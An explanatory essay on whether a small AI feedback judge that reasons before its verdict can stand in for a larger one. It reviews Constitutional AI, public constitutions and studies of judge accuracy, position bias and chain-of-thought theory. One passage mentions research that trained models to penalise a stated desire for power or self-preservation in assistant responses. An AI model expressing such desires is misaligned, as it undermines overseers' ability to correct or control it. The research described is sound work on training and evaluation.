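# Can reasoning before a verdict replace a larger judge in AI feedback?

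## How AI feedback applies written principles

AI feedback is a method of training a language model on another language model's verdicts. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model is trained on tens of thousands of these choices. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, using a written instruction, called a principle, that describes what to look for. The full list of principles is called a constitution. The model that compares the responses is the feedback model, or judge, and the model that learns from its verdicts is the trained assistant.

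Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known version of AI feedback based on written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to supervise models with far fewer human labels and to state the goals of training in a text short enough for anyone to read. They found that more capable models were better at telling which response was harmful. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the judge's capability limits the quality of AI feedback in *Living constitutions*, a paper on how a country might write a constitution for its own language model.

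A large judge is expensive to run over the hundreds of thousands of comparisons that training can take, but a small one applies subtle principles less reliably. Developers can let the small judge write out its reasoning before it answers, and the question is how far that makes up for its size.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

Bai and colleagues first had an assistant criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then trained it on the rewrites. The feedback stage that followed had six steps.

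1. The developers collect prompts. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest.
2. The assistant writes two responses to each prompt.
3. A program draws one principle at random from the constitution, which in this case held 16. One of them asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give.
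4. The judge reads the conversation, the principle and the two responses, which appear as options A and B. The program reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each option and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. If A gets 0.7, then 0.7 is the label. A label of this kind is a soft label; a hard label would record only that A won.
5. A preference model learns from the labelled pairs to give any single response a score. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)), and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. Bai and colleagues mixed in 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
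6. The assistant goes through reinforcement learning: it writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The assistant is trained on scores from a model that imitates the judge, rather than directly on the judge's verdicts. The judge's random errors largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, passes into the scores. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards whatever the bias favours.

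### Public constitutions

Anthropic's staff wrote the company's early constitutions, so a small group chose the values. A public constitution instead draws its principles from the views of a defined population. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Anthropic built with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Moderation cut the statements to 275.

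Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the team kept statements that both groups supported. It measured support with group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just short of the effective cut-off of 0.723. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution has 75 principles.

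One principle favours whichever response "most provides balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". It merges three statements from participants, one of which mentioned only "both sides of the political spectrum". The merged wording covers any situation, so the judge has to work out what counts as a side. Other principles in the same list can conflict with it: one favours facts over opinion, another rewards a response for acknowledging more than one correct answer, and another penalises misinformation. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. The pipeline draws one principle per comparison, so no single verdict weighs two principles against each other. Instead, the preference model weighs them by averaging over labels that different principles produced.

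Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the trained assistant followed its constitution. They found that it showed less social bias than an assistant trained on Anthropic's own list, on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and that the two performed similarly in language and mathematics. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, the team wrote that using the same prompts for both constitutions was probably a mistake, since some public principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. A judge that must apply the balance principle to two replies about a recipe still has to pick one, so it will choose for some reason other than balance.

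Later projects have consulted the public in other ways. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the company's written specification for its models and adopted some changes where respondents disagreed with it. *Thomson* (2026), a model intended for national control, took its principles from an openly edited public constitution, and its developers called alignment to that constitution an aspiration and not a solved problem. Companies still write the best-known documents. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain observed that Anthropic has been open that its current 84-page constitution does not flow from the governed.

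### An invented case: Mill Street

The balance principle is harder to apply when two responses fail in different ways. In an invented case, a town has closed Mill Street to cars for a six-month trial. A resident pastes the council's report into a chat and asks whether the closure should become permanent. According to the report, traffic fell, shop takings held steady, and ambulances used a lane the council had kept open and were not delayed. The assistant writes two responses.

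- Response A argues for the closure. Every claim in it matches the report, but the opponents get half a sentence.
- Response B has a heading and a paragraph for each side, at equal length and in the same mild tone. Among the opponents' points it states that ambulances could not get through during the trial, and it leaves that claim standing beside the true ones.

The principle, also invented, reads: "Choose the response that gives the more balanced information."

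Suppose the townspeople who wrote the principle meant balance among true claims and would choose A. To agree with them, a judge has to find the ambulance claim, compare it with the report, conclude that a falsehood does not count as a side, and weigh that against A's thin treatment of the opponents, whereas it can choose B just by registering two paragraphs of equal length. In most pairs, surface cues such as headings, length and tone go together with real balance, so a judge that relies on them is usually right, and nothing in ordinary practice corrects the habit. A small model also has less computation available before it answers, and checking a claim takes more computation than registering surface cues.

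There is some evidence that judges respond to wording and style in this way. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had a small judge, Llama-3-8B, apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations. Its choices were closer to those of human raters when principles were worded positively, such as "most reliable", than when they were worded negatively, such as "least unreliable". The two phrases mean the same thing, which suggests that the wording itself changed some verdicts.

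A larger judge can still be influenced by style. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines pairs of stories in which one story came from a model that reasons before it writes. Human readers favoured that story in 58.0% of their votes on individual qualities. Five configurations of an AI judge, none especially small, favoured it in 87.4% to 98.8% of decisive comparisons, and this preference was partly associated with surface style.

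### Ways of asking for a verdict

A direct verdict is an answer that the judge gives without writing any reasoning first. The prompt in step 4 of the pipeline ends with "The answer is:", and the judge's next output is the letter of an option. With a chain of thought, the judge writes its reasoning before its answer. Bai and colleagues obtained one by ending the prompt with "Let's think step-by-step", and they supplied a few hand-written examples of such reasoning. In the Mill Street example, a useful chain of thought would compare the ambulance claim in B with the sentence in the report that contradicts it.

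Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. The units of text in this reasoning are called thinking tokens. Some recent models, called hybrid models, let the user switch the reasoning on or off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) uses the two modes of each hybrid model as a matched pair, which separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of size.

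Judges also differ in how many responses they read at once. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads both responses and names the better one. In single-response scoring, it grades each response separately, and the higher grade wins. The two methods can pick different winners. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which a judge grades each response twice and counts as consistent if the response with the higher average also wins the direct comparison.

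Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) took single-response scoring much further in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to break Anthropic's constitution into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in their experiments, with a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. Liberal and conservative argument are separate items, so a response that develops both positions scores differently from one that develops neither. With similar items for Mill Street, A would get a high mark for the case in favour and a low one for the case against, and B would get two high marks. An accuracy item could pick up the false claim about ambulances, but someone would still have to decide how many marks for balance a false claim should cancel out. Gaebler and colleagues estimated their starting weights from rankings by the models they were training, which had between 12 and 20 billion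 parameters, so current versions of the pipeline already use small judges.

### Measuring how much of the gap reasoning closes

The usual yardstick is accuracy, the share of comparisons on which the judge's choice matches a reference label. Three accuracies on the same comparisons are enough to say how far reasoning makes up for size:

gap closed = (small judge with reasoning − small judge direct) ÷ (large judge direct − small judge direct)

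If a small judge scores 66% with direct verdicts and 74% with reasoning, and a large judge scores 82% with direct verdicts, reasoning has closed 8 of the 16 points between them, a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the small judge has caught up, a ratio above 1 means it has overtaken the large judge, and a negative ratio means reasoning made it worse. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two judges' direct-verdict scores are close. On a test of 438 comparisons, the number Bai and colleagues used, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so a two-point gap is hard to tell from noise.

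The formula also overstates the small judge's relative performance, because it ignores that the large judge can reason too. If reasoning lifted the large judge in the example from 82% to 86%, the small one would still trail it by 12 points. The experiments in *Reasoning Is Not Free* indicate that larger judges have less room to improve, since they start from a higher accuracy. Reasoning in both judges should therefore narrow the gap between them in many cases, but the formula doesn't measure by how much. The formula is suitable when a developer would otherwise run the large judge without reasoning.

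Measuring accuracy requires an agreed right answer. In the Mill Street case, A was right only by stipulation. A reader who takes the principle literally could defend B, and a test with A as the correct answer would count that reading as an error. Voting on the principle does not settle the matter either, since Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle in general and disagree about how to carry it out. Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution should mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and should include the minority's wording beside the majority's for contested provisions. Of these three kinds, only settled provisions suit a single reference label.

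Judges differ over what a principle favours. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that different models agreed on 73% of such votes, while a model agreed with itself on 81%. The mix of clear and disputed cases in a test can therefore affect a judge's measured accuracy more than the judge's settings do. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges at their default reasoning effort were right on 96.8% of the near-unanimous cases and 64.2% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 96.1% and 64.5% at low effort.

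### The kinds of study that bear on the question

No single experiment shows whether a small judge that reasons can replace a larger one. The relevant work is of seven kinds.

- Theorists study what a model can compute by writing intermediate steps that it cannot compute in one pass.
- On/off comparisons run the same judge on the same pairs with and without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is one such study of small judges, and it includes a warning about relying on very small ones.
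- Rule tests use a rule set, a written list of explicit rules that a response must obey. The right answer is then much less open to dispute than it is on Mill Street.
- Confidence measurements check the judge's stated probabilities against how often it is right. They matter because the preference model learns from those probabilities.
- Interventions on cues alter one feature of a response and record whether the verdict moves. An experimenter could strip the headings from B, for example, and then look at whether the judge's written reasons had ever mentioned them.
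- Training runs carry the labels through to a finished assistant, since more accurate labels need not produce a better one.
- Cost counts set the tokens or computing operations of the small judge's reasoning against those of the larger judge's direct verdict.

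## The first labelling experiments, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues asked for verdicts both with and without reasoning first, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

| | Direct verdict | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text | A chat model trained on human feedback to be helpful |
| Layout | A multiple-choice question | The same question, put as a user's request to an assistant |
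| End of the prompt | "The answer is:" | "Let's think step-by-step" |
| Worked examples | Question and answer | Question, hand-written reasoning and answer |
| Label | The judge's own probabilities | Probabilities clamped to between 40% and 60% |

The team switched to the chat model because it usually wrote better reasoning. Any difference between the two sets of labels could therefore come from the reasoning, the model or the clamping.

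The hand-written reasoning was short. In one example, the user wants an essay outline with numbered sections, and the reasoning leads to the response that numbers them. In another, one response attributes to Hillary Clinton accusations made against her husband, and the reasoning leads to the other response because it is more honest. The program inserted a randomly drawn principle into each example but left the reasoning unchanged. The examples could therefore show a judge how to spot a factual error or a missed instruction, but not how to read a particular principle closely.

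### Larger judges gained more from reasoning

The test had 438 comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers had chosen the better response in each. An earlier project supplied 221 of them, and models could already get well over 90% of those right. Bai and colleagues wrote the other 217, which were harder and mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, the worse response was evasive. A strong judge had little room to improve on the old comparisons, so most of any improvement had to come from the new ones.

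Chain of thought improved accuracy significantly for the larger models. When large judges gain more than small ones, having both reason before a verdict widens the gap between them. If reasoning made up for size, the small judges should have gained the most.

One plausible explanation is that a chain of thought helps only when most of its steps are right, and a small model gets more of them wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern with extra guidance in the prompt, such as examples of how to judge. The guidance improved most models with at least 14 billion parameters, but most smaller models could not make use of it. The largest models in the 2022 experiments had 52 billion parameters, but parameter counts are hard to compare across years because later models tend to be more capable at the same size.

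Averaging the probabilities that followed five separate chains of thought, all written by the judge for the same comparison, gave a further small gain. Based on the trend across model sizes, the team expected judges above 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### Critiques helped smaller models more

The stage before labelling, in which the assistant criticised and rewrote its own answers, showed the opposite pattern. Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise answers with and without first writing a critique, and scored all the revisions for harmlessness with one 52-billion-parameter preference model. Critiques raised the smaller models' scores but made no noticeable difference to the large models' scores.

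Mistakes matter less when a model revises its own answer than when it chooses between two similar responses. The team found that many critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original answers. A model that overstates the harm in its answer will still tend to rewrite it more cautiously, which improves its harmlessness score. When a model compares two similar responses, however, one wrong step in its reasoning can reverse the verdict. The critique result therefore shows that a small model can benefit from its own written text, but it is weak evidence that a small model would judge better by reasoning first.

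Later work on critiques partly supports this. In *Reflect* (2026), a model checks and revises its answers against a constitution. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the smallest gained the most. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. Self-critique clearly reduced harm in the two based on Meta's Llama but had less effect on the other two, so size alone does not predict the benefit. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the whole Constitutional AI workflow with Llama 3-8B. The success rate of attacks on the model fell by 40.8%, but its helpfulness score fell by 9.8% and the final model showed signs of collapse, which Zhang attributed to training a small model on its own poor-quality output.

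### Assistants trained on the two sets of labels

Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants in open-ended conversations. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots, and were told to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless. The assistant trained on reasoned labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct verdicts. Both were significantly more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback.

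A small shift towards harmlessness with some loss of helpfulness is weak evidence of better judgement, because a judge that was only stricter would produce the same shift. The chat model that wrote the reasoning may have been stricter than the pretrained model.

Anthropic's next paper on the method, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), labelled subtler faults, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A pretrained model gave its verdicts directly, without reasoning first, using four principles per trait and a few worked examples. Size still mattered, this time in the preference models trained on the labels. Only a large preference model could recognise a trait such as a wish to keep one's options open, and the ability appeared abruptly as size increased.

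### Google's comparison within one family of judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) removed one of the confounds by keeping the judge the same. The Google study, first released in 2023, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its judges were PaLM 2 models that had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning.

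The reasoning procedure had two steps:

1. The prompt asks the judge to explain which response is better, and the judge writes a rationale of up to 512 tokens.
2. The program appends the rationale to the original prompt, adds an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", and reads off the probabilities of "1" and "2".

To get a direct verdict, the program skipped the first step. In both cases it showed each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

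The judges compared two summaries of a Reddit post, or two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of the three tasks. Each judge was scored on how often it agreed with the human annotator who had labelled the pair. The table gives the large judge's agreement when it gave its verdict directly, then when it reasoned first.

| Instructions and worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
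|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no examples | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

Reasoning helped consistently only on summaries, and never by more than 1.4 points. With samples of this size, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gains were largest with basic instructions, perhaps because the detailed instructions already listed what the judge should check. On harmlessness, the task closest to Constitutional AI, reasoning lowered agreement whenever the prompt included worked examples. The best harmlessness prompt (72.1%) had basic instructions, two examples and no reasoning, and Lee and colleagues used it to produce their training labels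 for that task.

Averaging over several rationales lowered agreement on summaries. A single rationale, written by taking the most likely word at each step, gave 78.0%. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled rationales gave 76.2% at a low randomness setting and 72.8% at the highest, and four samples gave about the same agreement as 16. In one of the sampled rationales, the judge credited a summary about sick kittens with naming their illness, when only the other summary had named it.

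This does not necessarily contradict the small gain Bai and colleagues found from five samples. Lee and colleagues compared an average of random samples with the single most likely rationale, and the average can be worse than that rationale but still better than one random sample.

### Small labellers at Google

On the summaries, agreement fell with the size of the judge, from 78.0% for PaLM 2 L to 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. The large model's 78.0% is its score with detailed instructions and reasoning, so the smaller two almost certainly reasoned as well. Lee and colleagues give no direct-verdict scores for the smaller two, so the gap closed can't be calculated. It was clearly less than 1, because the large judge reached 77.4% with direct verdicts and the same instructions, about 15 points above the smallest judge's reasoned verdicts and almost 4 above the middle one's.

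Part of the small judges' problem was position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When the program swapped the two summaries, an unbiased judge should have changed its answer from "1" to "2" or the reverse. The large judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those pairs, the smallest judge nearly always chose the second summary. All three judges had written a rationale before answering, so reasoning did not remove the smallest judge's crude bias on more than half of the pairs.

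Even so, the smallest judge's labels were good enough to train on. The researchers used them to train an assistant, the same size as that judge, to write summaries. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of the untrained starting model 68% of the time, against 71% for an assistant trained on the large judge's labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both assistants wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which raters tend to like, and after a correction for length both figures were 59%.

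Random errors that cancel out over many labels may explain part of this. The preference model trained on the smallest judge's labels agreed with human choices on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.7% for the judge itself, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The test could also have missed a real difference between the two assistants, because raters compared each one only with a weak starting model and not with the other.

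The smallest judge did better still without reasoning. In a variant the researchers call direct RLAIF, it scored each summary from 1 to 10, and the score was used in reinforcement learning without a preference model. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to the one trained on the same judge's reasoned comparisons 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suspected that the preference model had been losing information and had become outdated as the assistant's responses changed during training. For this small judge, how its verdicts were used in training may have mattered more than whether it reasoned.

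A further experiment trained two assistants on the large judge's labels. The first used labels from detailed instructions with reasoning, and the second used labels from basic instructions without it. Raters preferred the first assistant 59% of the time (55% after the length correction). Its labels were 1.9 points more accurate, but detailed instructions alone account for 1.3 of those points, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. However, the preference model trained on the second set of labels agreed with held-out human choices more often, 77.9% of the time against 74.2%.

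Lee and colleagues also pointed out that the judge labels each pair once and is not needed again, so a larger one "is not necessarily prohibitively expensive". That weakens the case for replacing a larger judge, at least when its labels are used to train a preference model, which then trains the assistant.

### Tests with firmer right answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response follows the user's instruction and the other does not, which avoids most disputes over the right answer. Experts agreed on 94% of the answers, compared with 66% and 63% agreement between annotators on two widely used datasets. In 319 of the pairs, the wrong response was deliberately made attractive, with a more polished tone or better formatting.

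GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged pairs of responses using a few general rules, such as to check first whether a response carries out the instruction. It scored 83.7% with direct verdicts and 80.2% when it wrote a concise rationale first, and its accuracy fell on all five subsets of the test. Its verdicts also changed more often when the two responses swapped places. It scored 85.2% when it first wrote its own answer to the instruction and compared the responses with it, which suggests that a judge benefits more from a reference answer than from writing a rationale.

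*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found the same need in a weaker judge, GPT-3.5. The researchers, at the Chinese company Tencent, had it compare responses in Chinese and English, reason about them and then score each one. Human checkers agreed with 78% of its preferences on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. When the researchers supplied the correct answers and split the judging into stages, agreement rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. They did not test the judge without reasoning, so how much the reasoning helped is unknown, but it did not make up for not knowing the answer.

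The faults in these labels affected the assistant. After training on the reasoned labels without the correct answers, it won 58% of comparisons with its earlier version, but the share of its responses that raters found satisfactory fell from 63% to 58%. Li and colleagues attributed the wins mainly to style, especially longer and more detailed answers.

### Limits of the early designs

None of these judges had been trained to reason before judging. They wrote rationales because they were prompted to, and the rationales could be very short. In the Google study they averaged 61 tokens, perhaps 45 words. A judge can state an opinion about two summaries in that space but can hardly check their claims one by one. A weak result from such a judge is therefore little evidence about a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length.

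Another limit is that the accuracies measure agreement with reference labels, which are human annotators' preferences in the Google study and the choices of the researchers who wrote the comparisons in the set of 438. Lee and colleagues were reassured that their best judge's 78% on summaries slightly exceeded the 73–77% at which human annotators agree with one another. The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the human one covers the whole dataset and the judge's covers only pairs on which annotators had been confident.

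Neither kind of label shows whether a judge applied a particular written principle. A judge could score well by predicting what people usually like, and on most pairs a principle about harm or helpfulness would favor the same response.

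## What reasoning before a verdict can add in theory

The rationales in the Google study were short, and longer ones should in theory help more. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces the next token. A judge that gives a direct verdict has to finish all its work within those layers. Writing first lets it record an intermediate result, read it back and continue, with another full pass through the network for every new token.

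### Written steps as extra depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the expressive power a transformer gains from written reasoning depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which a fixed number of rounds of parallel work can solve |
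| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | At least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a single state. For example, it can follow a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps. A transformer can do the same by writing down the ball's position after each swap, then using that position and the next swap to work out the next position. Without written steps, no single transformer can do this for lists of every length, unless two classes of problem that theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

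The general result is TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n), where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in t(n) steps, a transformer can solve it with about as many written steps. The right side means that any problem a transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, a Turing machine can solve with roughly t(n) cells of memory.

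The left side assumes an idealised transformer. Its attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier text, spreads evenly over the positions it selects, and a token cannot attend to itself. The network can normalise a chosen part of its internal state, and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that they studied what a transformer can express, not what it can learn. Some setting of the weights would use the written steps well, but training might not find it.

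Larger models usually have more layers, and reasoning before a verdict can in theory make up for having fewer. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), earlier work had shown that a chain of thought lets a transformer of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. But larger models also store more knowledge, and these theorems don't show that reasoning can replace it. They also don't specify how many tokens a particular comparison needs.

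### Computation in training and in use

Another argument for substitution comes from measurements. Developers can use computation, or compute, to train a model or to run it (inference). *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes several ways to trade one for the other, including chains of thought. It estimates that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by about a factor of 10.

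Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether extra compute at answer time can replace a larger model on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The small model could revise its answer repeatedly, or search among partial solutions using a verifier, a model trained to score each step. The team sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty for the small model and chose the best method for each level. This beat the usual approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and used as little as a quarter of the compute.

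Snell and colleagues compared the two models at equal total compute, counting training as well as inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the small one can generate M + 3(M − 1)/R times as many tokens, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number in the training data. With M = 14, the small model can generate about 258 times as many tokens at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79 and 16 times at R = 22, the three values they tested. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when R was low, and the larger one generally did better on hard questions or when R was high. Extra inference helped very little on the hardest questions.

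If both judges are already trained, choosing the smaller one saves nothing on training. The small judge's allowance then falls to about 14 times as many tokens as the larger one's, close to the least favourable case in the experiment. The small model's revisions also turned about 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones until the researchers added a verifier or a majority vote to choose among the answers. A judge can take a majority vote over several of its own verdicts, but it may not have a verifier, because a developer with a model good enough to verify them would probably use that model as the judge.

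Later results are more favourable to small models, mostly on the same kind of problem. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH questions, again with a separate model scoring the steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science questions as they would have from 10 times more training compute. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of another's compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match its score on graduate-level science questions, while the other model needed 111,300.

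Reasoning stops making up for a model's smaller size when a problem is too hard. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning on puzzles of adjustable complexity. Reasoning made no difference or did harm on simple puzzles, helped on puzzles of medium complexity, and made no difference on highly complex ones, where both versions scored zero.

### What reasoning cannot supply

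Every one of these tests used questions whose answers the model could derive. Some answers cannot be derived, such as a stranger's birthday. For these, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, proved a limit:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

The chain of thought T, which is everything the model writes while it reasons, comes entirely from the trained model p and the prompt c, so it cannot contain more information about the true answer A than they do. I(A; R | c) measures how much the final response R reveals about A to someone who already has the prompt.

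Zhao and colleagues separate compute-limited questions, where the model has the information but has not fully used it, from information-limited ones, where the information is missing or weak. In their test on hard research questions, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged.

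Longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a guess. In one example, the open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and made up supporting details as it reasoned.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts that it has stored but cannot readily produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those not stored. Larger models stored more facts. The share missing from Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A small judge that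 reasons can therefore still lack facts that a larger judge has stored.

The same limit extends to interpreting a vague principle. If neither the prompt nor the judge's training contains any sign of how the people who wrote the principle would apply it to a disputed case, the judge cannot discover their view by thinking and can only adopt an interpretation.

### Where chains of thought have helped

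Evidence from other tasks is broadly consistent with this. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

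The team's tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, had similar results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural, widely agreed formal system, such as arithmetic. On such problems, chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out the steps of a solution and keeping track of the results. Handing the steps to a conventional program usually worked better.

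Results were mixed on the tasks most similar to judging. Chain of thought helped greatly in one paper on evaluating dialogue, which used a private dataset, but not in two papers on scoring essays.

These were prompted chains of thought, and Sprague and colleagues called for research to move beyond them. Reasoning models have since done that, but the benefits remain uneven. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, and made little or no difference in 72 other domains. Outside formal problems, the clearest change is in factual recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helped even with simple questions that need no intermediate steps. Part of the gain came from the extra computation, whatever the tokens contained, and part from writing down related facts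 that led to the right one. When the model invented these related facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

### Three jobs in applying a principle

A judge applying a principle may have to check facts, check several conditions, and weigh considerations that no fixed rule ranks. The results so far suggest a different prediction for each task. These are only predictions, because none of the theorems or experiments involved a judge applying a written principle to two responses.

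**Checking facts.** In the Mill Street case, the council's report is in the prompt, so the judge has all the information it needs to test B's claims. Reasoning should therefore close much of the gap between a small judge and a large one. The gain should come from the extra passes that writing gives a small network. The theorem about serial steps doesn't explain it, because the claims do not depend on one another and a network could in principle check them all in parallel.

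If the resident had not pasted the report, neither judge would be likely to have the facts needed to check whether the trial delayed ambulances, and reasoning could not supply them. On better-known topics, the large judge would have an advantage because it has stored more facts. But the small judge only has to recognise a false claim, which is easier than answering a question from memory. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick out a correct answer from a list when they could not produce it.

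**Checking several conditions.** Suppose the townspeople had spelled out what they meant by balance. A response must contain no claim that the report contradicts, and any response that fails this test loses to one that passes. If both pass or both fail, the one that covers more of each side's main points wins. The judge can check the conditions in order and then apply the rule for combining them. This task resembles those on which chain of thought has helped most. For example, it produced large gains on the moral scenarios part of MMLU, which Sprague and colleagues attributed to a format that combines two independent questions into one. Reasoning should therefore close more of the gap here than on the other two jobs.

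The gain should shrink as the list of conditions grows, because each check is another chance for error. Suppose a judge gets each check right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the verdict wrong. With ten checks, its verdict will be right about 60% of the time. At 99% per check, the figure is about 90%. A small judge that makes more errors per step could therefore become less accurate by reasoning at length.

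**Weighing considerations.** The only criterion in the actual Mill Street principle is "the more balanced information", so a judge that has found the false claim must still decide whether it matters more than A giving the opponents only half a sentence. Reasoning can keep the judge from overlooking either fault, but the relative weight of the two has to come from its training. There is no calculation to carry out, and the judge may not know the townspeople's view.

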